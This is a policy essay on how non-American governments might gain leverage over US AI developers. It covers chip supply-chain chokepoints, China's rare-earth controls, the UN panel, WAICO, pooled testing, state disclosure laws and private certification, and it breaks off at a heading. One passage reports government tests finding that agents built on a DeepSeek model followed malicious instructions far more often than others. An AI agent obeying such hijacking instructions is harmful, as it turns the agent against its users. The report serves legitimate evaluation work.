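Middle powers can refuse to buy American AI, and a few could also refuse to sell what American developers need to build it. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips, but companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making advanced chips. In principle, one of these governments could withhold what its companies supply until Washington let an international body's inspectors into American laboratories. No government is known to have tried this, and each would have a lot to lose.

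### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips with American software, but other companies make them. Manufacturing depends on lithography, which uses light to print a circuit on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands makes every EUV machine. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) puts the price of one machine at up to $250 million. Each machine can contain 700,000 components from about 800 suppliers, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

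Before printing, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light strikes it. An anonymous market analysis, closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), puts Japan's share of photoresists above 90% and its share of the equipment for processing them at 96%. The exact figures are uncertain, but industry estimates have long put both shares at around 90%.

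TSMC in Taiwan then makes the chips. It earned 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include many ordinary chips, so they understate Taiwan's importance to AI. Maremonti reports that Taiwan makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, including virtually all the advanced processors used to train AI models.

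Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies dominate this market. In the second quarter, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

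TSMC and other Taiwanese companies join the processor and memory into one package. Server makers build the packages into racks and ship them to data centres, most of which are in the United States.

### What a threat to withhold would need

A threat to cut off chips or equipment can work only if American companies can't buy them elsewhere, any other supplier that could fill the gap joins in, and the suppliers can withstand the consequences long enough. The US government must also be able to meet the demand, or it can't end the cut-off by giving in. The table applies the first three conditions to each supplier.

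| Supplier | Could Americans buy elsewhere? | Whose agreement would it need? | What would it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | No, probably for many years | Taiwan's and South Korea's, unless it cut off their factories too | Sales, and American parts for its own machines |
| TSMC | Only a small part, from Samsung, Intel and TSMC's factories in Arizona | South Korea's would help, because of Samsung | Most of its revenue; Taiwan might lose American protection |
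| SK Hynix and Samsung | Partly, since Micron could expand | Both companies', or an order from Seoul | Very profitable sales; South Korea might lose American protection |
| Japanese materials and equipment makers | Not soon for the best photoresists | Many companies', or an order from Tokyo | Sales to Taiwan and South Korea as well as to Americans |

Any of these governments could stop its own companies' exports without asking the others, but it would struggle to hurt only the Americans. ASML sells its machines to chip factories, so if the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American factories, OpenAI could still use chips made in Taiwan. To prevent this, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC as well, or persuade Taiwan to withhold the chips.

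TSMC has a similar problem because it sells to Nvidia, which supplies nearly everybody. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to train models for robots on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. If Taiwan stopped TSMC from filling Nvidia's orders, both Noetra and the American developers would lose their chips. Nvidia could promise to sell the chips only in Japan and Europe, but the US government could forbid it to keep that promise.

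The suppliers have little history of acting together against Washington. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply chains, and Taiwan has guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter saying countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings notes that this wording could apply to independent projects by middle powers as well as to Chinese ones. Nobody has confirmed that Washington sent the letter.

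Middle powers cooperate on technology without the United States or China. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* counts 186 instances between 2020 and July 2025. But these agreements mostly help the participants build or trade something. A joint embargo would cost all of them money, and any supplier that kept selling could take the others' customers.

Taiwan may have the strongest position in the supply chain, but it depends on American arms to deter a Chinese invasion. It also imports about 97% of its energy, mostly by sea. It isn't a member of the United Nations, and China would probably oppose letting it join an international AI body. If Taiwan used its supply-chain position to support such a body, it could lose American protection and still be refused membership.

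South Korea also relies on American protection. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) describe Seoul's current strategy as aligning with the United States to build industrial and geopolitical leverage. An embargo on memory chips would sacrifice that relationship.

The last condition depends on what the supplier demands. The president can suspend a tariff in a day, but Congress would have to pass a law to let foreign inspectors enter the laboratories of unwilling companies. A supplier would do better to ask for something the Commerce Department could grant without a vote in Congress, such as exempting UK AISI and other public evaluators from orders like the one in June 2026. A demand to stop training better models would be far harder to win, because an administration that sees AI as a contest with China would probably accept a chip shortage rather than agree.

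### What the United States could do in return

American export rules cover foreign-made products in two main ways. Under the *de minimis* rule, a product needs an American licence for certain destinations if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a product with no American parts can need a licence if its manufacturer used American technology or software, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses both.

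These rules let Washington forbid a sale but not force one. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's deliveries to American factories, the Commerce Department couldn't order ASML to resume them. But ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, and makes some of its inspection tools in San Jose. It also uses EUV technology under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If Washington blocked the parts or withdrew the licence, ASML couldn't build EUV machines for anyone once its stocks ran out. This would hurt the United States too, because TSMC's expansion depends on those machines.

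Negotiations over ASML's exports give some evidence of how American and Dutch officials judged this balance. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at UK AISI, interviewed former officials from both countries about the talks, which took place between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than EUV that can still make fairly advanced chips. The two governments made a deal in January 2023, and the Dutch introduced export licensing that June.

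The Dutch did get something in return. Before the deal, the United States restricted its own equipment makers' sales to China, partly to show that it would share the cost. ASML also kept shipping under Dutch licences, and China's share of its sales of immersion DUV machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. After American officials complained, the Dutch revoked some of the licences. In October 2023 the United States had already lowered the *de minimis* threshold to zero for some ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so that a single controlled American part could bring a machine under American law.

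None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. They held back mainly to preserve alliances, and several regretted not pushing harder. Former officials have reason to say they weren't afraid, however. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from the United States, so the interviews can't show what such a threat would have achieved. Still, if American officials gave little thought to ASML's monopoly, it gave the Dutch less leverage than one might expect.

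Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 that would give allied governments 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 more, to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they do not, the Commerce Department could itself have to restrict foreign equipment, including repairs and software updates for machines already in China (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk.

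The Dutch government called the bill's reach over foreign companies unacceptable (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In late November the Dutch foreign minister said he was focused on stopping the bill from passing, while its sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Netherlands has lobbied Congress and the administration but isn't known to have threatened to interrupt ASML's deliveries to anyone.

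The United States could also retaliate outside the chip industry. Brookings expects that even a peaceful effort by middle powers to build their own AI capacity could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip exports, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to apply pressure, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. An embargo would presumably provoke a stronger response.

The suppliers also need their American customers. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI, provided 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $32 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Much of that comes from American companies. SK Hynix has promised at least half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 large customers, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*. A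 government order might excuse SK Hynix from those contracts, but the customers would have good reason to buy more from Micron afterwards.

### How much would a cut-off slow a developer?

A cut-off stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and would normally double it every year. After a one-year halt it still has 100 units instead of 200, so it has half of what it would have had but no less than it has today. More generally, a halt of $h$ years leaves it with a fraction $2^{-h}$ of its expected compute, or about 71% after six months and 25% after two years. (This ignores worn-out chips, which would lower the figures slightly.)

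Stopping deliveries of lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. The table is based on the assumptions that a new machine starts to raise chip output one year after delivery and that all growth in output comes from new machines. The second assumption exaggerates ASML's influence, since better designs also make chips faster.

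| What happens in the first year | Compute today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| No new chips | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| No new lithography machines | 100 | 200 | 300 |

If the factories get no new machines in the first year, they add 100 units in each of the two years, instead of 100 and then 200. The developer sees no shortfall in the first year, but by the end of the second year it has three-quarters of what it expected. ASML could act faster by withdrawing the engineers who maintain its machines, but this would hurt TSMC before it hurt any American developer.

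The delay favours Washington because a supplier loses revenue from the first day and may face retaliation within a week, while the developer loses only growth. The developer can also move chips from serving customers to training its next model, so the most advanced and potentially most dangerous work might be the last to slow down. But investors would react at once. American technology companies have borrowed and spent heavily in expectation of rapid growth, and a falling stock market could put pressure on a president long before developers ran short of compute.

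An embargo would also make countries with few AI chips wait for more, while American developers kept their lead in installed compute. An international body would therefore find it hard to present the embargo as a defence of poorer countries.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has had more success against the United States by threatening its supply of rare earths. Some of these 17 metals go into the strong magnets in cars, weapons and industrial machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them. In October it added five more and extended its control to some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used similar rules for semiconductors, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

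Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. China's threat to restrict supplies had therefore helped it win a concession on American export controls.

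Beijing gave up only part of its leverage, because it kept the April licensing in force. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension of the October controls by just two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended until 27 January a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Many saw that ban, introduced in December 2024, as retaliation for American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

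China meets the four conditions much better than the chip suppliers do. It produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It needed no other government's agreement to restrict exports, rare earths bring in only a small part of its export income, and Trump could grant what it wanted without Congress. It doesn't rely on American soldiers for its defence. The Netherlands may have an even stronger monopoly in EUV machines, but it has none of these other advantages.

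The controls also encouraged investment in supplies from outside China. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for some of its output. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China keeps its advantage for now, but each new threat to restrict exports makes this investment easier to justify.

Middle powers' experience with using chips as leverage is less encouraging. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Also in September, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended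 them within days to allow talks. A dispute with Washington would be far riskier for Taiwan than this one was.

### Are the chokepoints a strong card?

Those who see chip equipment as a source of leverage start from monopolies such as ASML's. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said during the 2022 talks that Washington couldn't simply impose its rules "because the Americans need us too." Bond University argues that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in the chip contest, and that its erratic trade policy gives the Netherlands less reason to accept lost sales in China. According to a 2026 project description from the Bennett School, ASML's machines could even be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced AI chips.

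Brookings, by contrast, argues that middle powers shouldn't use their positions as suppliers to exert pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls controls on ASML's exports an "appealing desperation move" for countries that AI has left behind, although such controls might not serve Dutch or European economic interests.

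The two camps agree more than they seem to. ASML's machines are irreplaceable for now, since developing EUV took decades and cost tens of billions of dollars. This shows only that a cut-off would hurt. A government that imposed one would also have to withstand the response, and neither Bond University nor the Bennett School explains how the Netherlands would do so.

Some suppliers have more reason than others to worry that customers will replace them. When Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, used for cleaning and etching, and Japanese producers lost business. The best photoresists were much harder to replace. Among today's suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung are more exposed than ASML because Micron already makes memory chips too. Some American officials had a similar worry, and told Dylan that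 using the foreign direct product rule too early might have led allies to remove American components from their products.

The suppliers might gain more by offering something than by threatening to withhold it. Chatham House recommends that middle powers trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. South Korea could, for example, offer an American company priority for scarce memory chips if the company gave Korean evaluators early access to its models. Such a deal would give the company a reason to press Washington for the necessary permissions, but it wouldn't let anyone inspect a developer that declined the offer.

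### Energy, sites, minerals and skilled staff

Energy could give more states something to bargain with. According to Chatham House's 2026 analysis, energy may offer middle powers their highest potential leverage and could plausibly become the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. The United Arab Emirates has already used energy, capital and a useful location to secure American chips, models and data centres, though it did not bargain for a right to inspect the technology. Leicht calls the Emirates' effort the only partly public case of a middle power playing serious AI geopolitics.

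Most countries can currently use their energy only to negotiate better terms with AI developers. Canada, Sweden, Finland and the Gulf states all want data centres, so a developer that dislikes one country's conditions can try another. These countries could require inspection in every data centre permit if they agreed on the same conditions, or if electricity became so scarce that developers needed nearly all of them.

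Hosting data centres gives a country what Chatham House calls partial sovereignty gains. A company can choose among many sites before it builds but can't move the data centre afterwards, so the host country's bargaining power grows once construction is finished. If the country then adds an unexpected requirement to accept inspections, it may deter the next investor. Writing the requirement into the first contract would be safer, even if the company asks for cheaper electricity in return.

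Critical minerals give bargaining power, but China has most of it because refining is more concentrated than mining. A country that mines rare earths and sends them to China for processing can ask for a better price or a new refinery, but it can't decide who receives the finished metal. Qatar has a somewhat stronger position because it supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted those exports and showed how much Qatar depends on that route.

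Skilled staff give governments the least leverage, because a democracy can't easily forbid its engineers to work abroad. It can offer them better pay, research posts and visas for their colleagues, but American companies can usually offer more. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. A steady stream of British AI researchers then moved to the United States or left universities for industry.

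## What can be built without the US federal government

States can do a lot of international work on AI without American consent. They can assess published research, write tests, and run them on any model they can download or buy access to. Most of the institutions that might do this are very new, and all of them struggle to learn anything about a model before its developer releases it.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

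In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, so at most two can be American, although the United States has almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The panel reports each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its scope.

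The United States couldn't block the UN's AI panel, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though two of its 40 members are American.

Funding is a bigger problem than the vote. Under the resolution, the panel has no budget of its own, and the Secretary-General must support it from existing resources. The UN is short of money, partly because the United States, its largest contributor, is far behind on its dues. But a secretariat for 40 part-time scientists is cheap, and a few other governments could pay for it.

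The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 even though the United States declined to back it. Bengio chairs the report, which draws on more than 100 experts and has its secretariat at UK AISI. The UN panel could do similar work with a wider membership, but its members had only about five months between their appointment and the first Global Dialogue, which the resolution had set for Geneva in July 2026.

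The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss AI governance and the panel's findings. Its co-chairs write a summary instead of negotiating a text, so governments can't block the result but don't have to act on it. The Geneva meeting therefore couldn't commit anyone to a test or an inspection. The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

The UN could also help share AI's benefits. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. If donors contribute, the fund could pay for training and computers without anyone's permission.

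### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China set up WAICO outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) reports, though Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day he told a conference there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight months earlier, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group, had argued for a system with the UN at its centre and listed WAICO as one of China's contributions. WAICO is compatible with a UN-centred system as long as it doesn't compete with the UN's own panel and Dialogue for money and attention.

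The 29 founders included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Supercar Blondie, a website better known for cars, published a full list that matches those totals in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

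Public accounts of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement say much more about its aims than its powers. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body, also lists wider access to AI technology and services as an aim. Neither mentions inspectors, penalties, membership fees or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect.

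China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to the text in Beijing Daily. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first member to do so. He said the organisation was still in preparation and would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So far WAICO has recruited members but isn't known to have tested a model or written a standard.

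WAICO could become useful for training officials, sharing cheap models and agreeing standards for their use. It is the only new AI body whose members include China, where Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. China already requires safety assessments for some public AI services and could share what it learns from them with the other members. But China, which also hosts WAICO, could withhold Chinese models from those members.

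WAICO has no authority over the five leading Western developers. The United States hosts all but 28% of the world's AI compute, and WAICO's members host well under that 28%. American cloud companies do run data centres in the member countries Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa. Those governments could pass laws to let WAICO's inspectors in, but they would risk losing future investment.

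Even buying access to American models could be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and Anthropic also refuses companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. A testing laboratory in Shanghai would probably have to ask a laboratory in another country, such as Brazil, to run its tests on Claude.

### What middle powers could pool

Middle powers could also build a coalition of their own in which each member contributes what it does best, as *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes. It describes an "N-2 problem", in which only two of the world's N states can hope to control the whole chain of AI production and the rest depend on one or both of them. García-Herrero and Dutta base this proposal on the differing strengths of seven economies, which they scored on eleven layers of AI production and seven kinds of governance power. The economies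 strongest in governance, such as the European Union and India, were among the weakest producers, while Taiwan was strong in chips and weak in governance.

A coalition of ten dependent countries would still be dependent. García-Herrero and Dutta accept this, but argue that a modest amount of shared compute would make the dependence reversible. If an American model became unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June, members could move their most important work to shared machines, continue testing and negotiate for the model's return. This is plausible, since the shared chips would keep running, but the coalition would still need models to run on them, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

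*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also recommends small groups of countries with complementary strengths. It suggests that members aim for "functional equivalence", keeping different rules and technical methods if these give equally good security and accountability. In testing, this would let Canada accept a Japanese result without adopting Japan's procedures. Britain could then specialise in biological risks, for example, while Singapore tested models in Asian languages. The institute network has already practised joint tests, so pooled testing is the easiest of these projects to start.

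Joint purchase of access would be harder to rely on. A group of governments could ask a developer for a lower price, early access for their evaluators and several months' notice before it withdrew a model. EU members got low prices when they bought COVID-19 vaccines together in 2020, but AstraZeneca delivered only about a quarter of the doses it had promised for the first three months of 2021. The EU took the company to court, but this brought no extra doses that spring. A contract with Anthropic would be weaker still, because an American export order would excuse the company from keeping it.

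Europe already has some shared compute. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and more than 30 countries, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and owns or co-owns several supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. It could run extensive tests on any open-weight model, though researchers in other sciences also need it.

A joint frontier model is much more expensive. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are together forecast to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The table compares that sum with three possible pooled budgets. The first and last are invented, and the second is the size of the fund Guterres has proposed for a different purpose.

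| Pooled budget per year | What it could buy | How long the five companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A testing institute with perhaps 200 researchers and rented compute | 75 minutes |
| $3 billion | A good research supercomputer and models well behind the frontier | A day and a half |
| $20 billion | Hardware worth nearly three times xAI's Colossus of March 2025, if nothing went on staff or electricity | Ten days |

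The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of a joint project. The five companies spend most of that money on serving customers, and a public laboratory wouldn't need to serve a billion people. Chinese developers have also stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. But they have large engineering teams, and a publicly funded laboratory could hardly distill American models without a legal dispute.

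In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded open model, and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. An inspector can learn more about how Apertus was made than about how any leading commercial model was made. However, Apertus was well behind the frontier when it was released, and it was trained on American-designed chips.

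A consortium with $20 billion a year would face the same problem with chips on a much larger scale. It would have to buy hundreds of thousands of them from Nvidia, and the US government could delay the export licences if it disliked the project. Members would also argue over which country got the data centre, who could use the model and whether to publish its weights. The project would be a poor use of money for monitoring American developers, because owning a frontier model doesn't confer the right to see someone else's.

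### Testing without permission

The American government has shown what an international body could learn from open-weight models. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models, which it had run on its own servers without DeepSeek having any say. Agents built on one of the models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American frontier models in the test. CAISI isn't a neutral judge of Chinese products, but anyone who doubts its result can download the same model and check.

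With a closed model, the body can buy access like any other customer. This access is enough to test whether the model gives dangerous advice, treats languages unequally or is easy to jailbreak. However, the developer can see the tests as they arrive, change the model between runs and close the account if the tester breaks its terms of use. Some tests for dangerous abilities look like the misuse those terms forbid. In 2024 a group of researchers asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith safety testing, and an international body should ask for the same promise in writing.

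Incident reports are another source. The OECD's incident monitor recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, according to data cited by the World Internet Conference. The monitor finds incidents in news stories, so some of the increase reflects growing press interest in AI. Reports from victims are more useful for judging a particular developer. For example, Hugging Face could describe the attack on its systems to the Security Council without OpenAI's consent. An international body could offer victims a standard form, technical help and a confidential place to report.

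Observers can also watch data centres from outside. Epoch AI estimates the power of large American sites by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is particularly informative because the number and type of units on a roof indicate how much heat the computers produce. An international body could use these methods to detect an unannounced site or one growing much faster than its owner had said.

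Monitoring with satellite images and building permits still depends partly on the United States. American local governments publish the permits, and several of the leading satellite-image companies are American. In March 2025 Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it received through a US government programme. The French company Airbus sells images sharp enough to show cooling units, so an international body could keep monitoring by satellite during a dispute with Washington, but it would lose the permits if local governments stopped publishing them.

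None of these methods reveals what an unreleased model can do. Tests of a released model may miss abilities that its unreleased successor already has, and satellite images can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Incident reports sometimes concern unreleased models, but only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. An international body that relied on these sources could warn that a large training run was possible, but it would have to wait for the developer's launch announcement to learn whether the run had taken place and what the model could do.

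### Laws in American states

State governments can compel some of the disclosure that an international body can't. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

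Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which makes California one of the few governments with a legal right to information about unreleased models. But each company chooses what to put in its summary, and the state doesn't test the models itself. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a frontier developer.

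New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also requires outside audits, which the other two laws do not. A foreign government could learn more from an audit than from a company's description of itself, if the auditor was independent and enough of the report became public.

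Anyone can read what companies publish under these laws, so a foreign body could compare the frameworks and check whether a company had followed its own. The confidential reports are much harder to get. California exempts them from public-records requests, and the act lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or international organisations. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, which could show trends but would be little help in investigating a particular model.

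California could change its law to let officials share more, but the US Constitution limits what a state may do abroad. States can't make treaties, and some agreements with foreign governments need the consent of Congress. California linked its market for carbon permits to Quebec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued to break the link, but a federal judge ruled for California in 2020. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. Despite the law's sympathetic aims, it interfered with the president's diplomacy. An informal exchange of safety reports between California and UK AISI would look more like the Quebec arrangement, while a state law that let foreign inspectors into laboratories against the president's wishes would be closer to the insurance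 law.

The federal government may also remove the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but an act of Congress can. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, which suggests that pre-emption without a federal replacement is unpopular. A federal law that copied California's disclosure rules and blocked the states from going further would have a better chance of passing. Foreign readers of the disclosures would lose little at first, but they would miss out on any stricter rules the states might have passed later.

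### Private certification

Companies can also accept rules from a private certifier. Ball (2025) proposed such a system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shortly before he joined the White House science office for several months. A government would authorise and supervise several private bodies that certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

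Two features of the proposal would suit an international body. The certifier would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, so it could cover what outside tests miss. It could also pass safety information between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

Ball thinks ordinary regulation would adapt too slowly to frontier AI, and he also sees shortcomings in international governance. Private certification could spread across borders faster than a treaty, because a company can sign a contract with the same certifier for its offices in London and San Francisco without any parliament having to ratify it. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies have spread a common security standard, PCI DSS, to shops around the world through such contracts.

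A shop that ignores PCI DSS can lose the right to take cards, but an AI developer that leaves its certifier might lose very little. Under Ball's plan, it would lose its protection from lawsuits, but that protection comes from a government's law and applies only in that government's jurisdiction. A certificate from an American scheme wouldn't protect OpenAI from a lawsuit in Brazil unless Brazil passed its own law. If neither the federal government nor the states offered protection, the certifier would need another way to keep its members, such as insurers or foreign governments that would deal only with certified companies.

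A developer could also switch to a less strict certifier. After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in 1992, environmental groups and companies founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests. The American forest industry soon started its own scheme, whose rules critics considered weaker. A company could drop the council's label and still put an environmental label on its paper. Ball's proposal guards against a race to the bottom mainly through government supervision of the certifiers. Internationally, that works only if governments supervise equally well or refuse to recognise certificates from countries with weaker supervision.

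### Start now or wait?

Supporters of an early start argue that a working body would be ready if the US government changed its mind. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum for research and advice, is a precedent. Canada and France developed it during Trump's first term, and his administration initially stayed out because it feared more bureaucracy. The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, explained that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's uses of technology. Joining was a small concession, since the partnership gave nobody power over American companies. But the administration changed its position quickly, and it could join only because the forum already existed, at least on paper.

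The history of copyright is less reassuring. Ten countries signed the Berne Convention in 1886 to protect each other's authors. The United States stayed out, partly because its own law required formalities such as registration. For much of the next century, American publishers obtained Berne protection by releasing their books in Canada on the same day as at home. After the Second World War, the United States backed a rival treaty with weaker requirements, the Universal Copyright Convention of 1952. It joined Berne in 1989, 103 years after the first signing, when its film, publishing and software companies wanted better protection abroad. Berne eventually prevailed over the rival treaty, but AI governance can't wait that long for the United States to join.

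Founding a body without the United States may make American membership less likely, which is a reason to wait. The first members would write the rules, and Washington might object to joining on terms it had no part in setting. It might also promote a rival, as it did with copyright. Two groups already exist, and Kenya is the only country among both the ten founders of the institute network and the 29 founders of WAICO. If each group develops its own tests, a developer could pass one group's tests and dismiss the other's as political.

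Waiting wouldn't undo that division, since China went ahead with WAICO anyway. It would also let Washington delay work that it has no legal power to stop, such as the UN panel's reports. And if a serious accident changed American opinion, governments would want trained staff and tested methods within weeks. The members of the nuclear test-ban network trained staff and tested methods without a treaty in force.

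The argument for waiting is stronger for projects that would force other countries to choose a side. A joint frontier model would cost billions and might provoke export restrictions before it produced anything. A treaty banning uncertified American models would invite threats like those that supporters of the shipping rules received. Neither project would give its founders the access they lack to unreleased American models.

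Shared test methods carry much less risk, and the founders can design them so that the United States can use them without joining anything. The founders could publish the code, compare results with CAISI on open-weight models and let American researchers help with revisions. CAISI might then run the same test on a closed model for its own reasons. If it released the score, Kenya and Japan could compare it with their own results without anyone negotiating an inspection.

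## Agreements that begin with the United States and China

Without the US government, other states can't make an American developer open an unreleased model to inspectors. An alternative is to start with the governments that have power over the leading developers, so the United States and China would agree first and other countries would join later. These two countries host about 82% of the world's AI compute and account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, so an agreement between them would cover most of what an inspector wants to see.

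Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent. In July 1963, after five years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred other states joined later, although they couldn't amend the treaty unless all three original parties agreed. France and China refused to join, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

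### The draft agreement of November 2025

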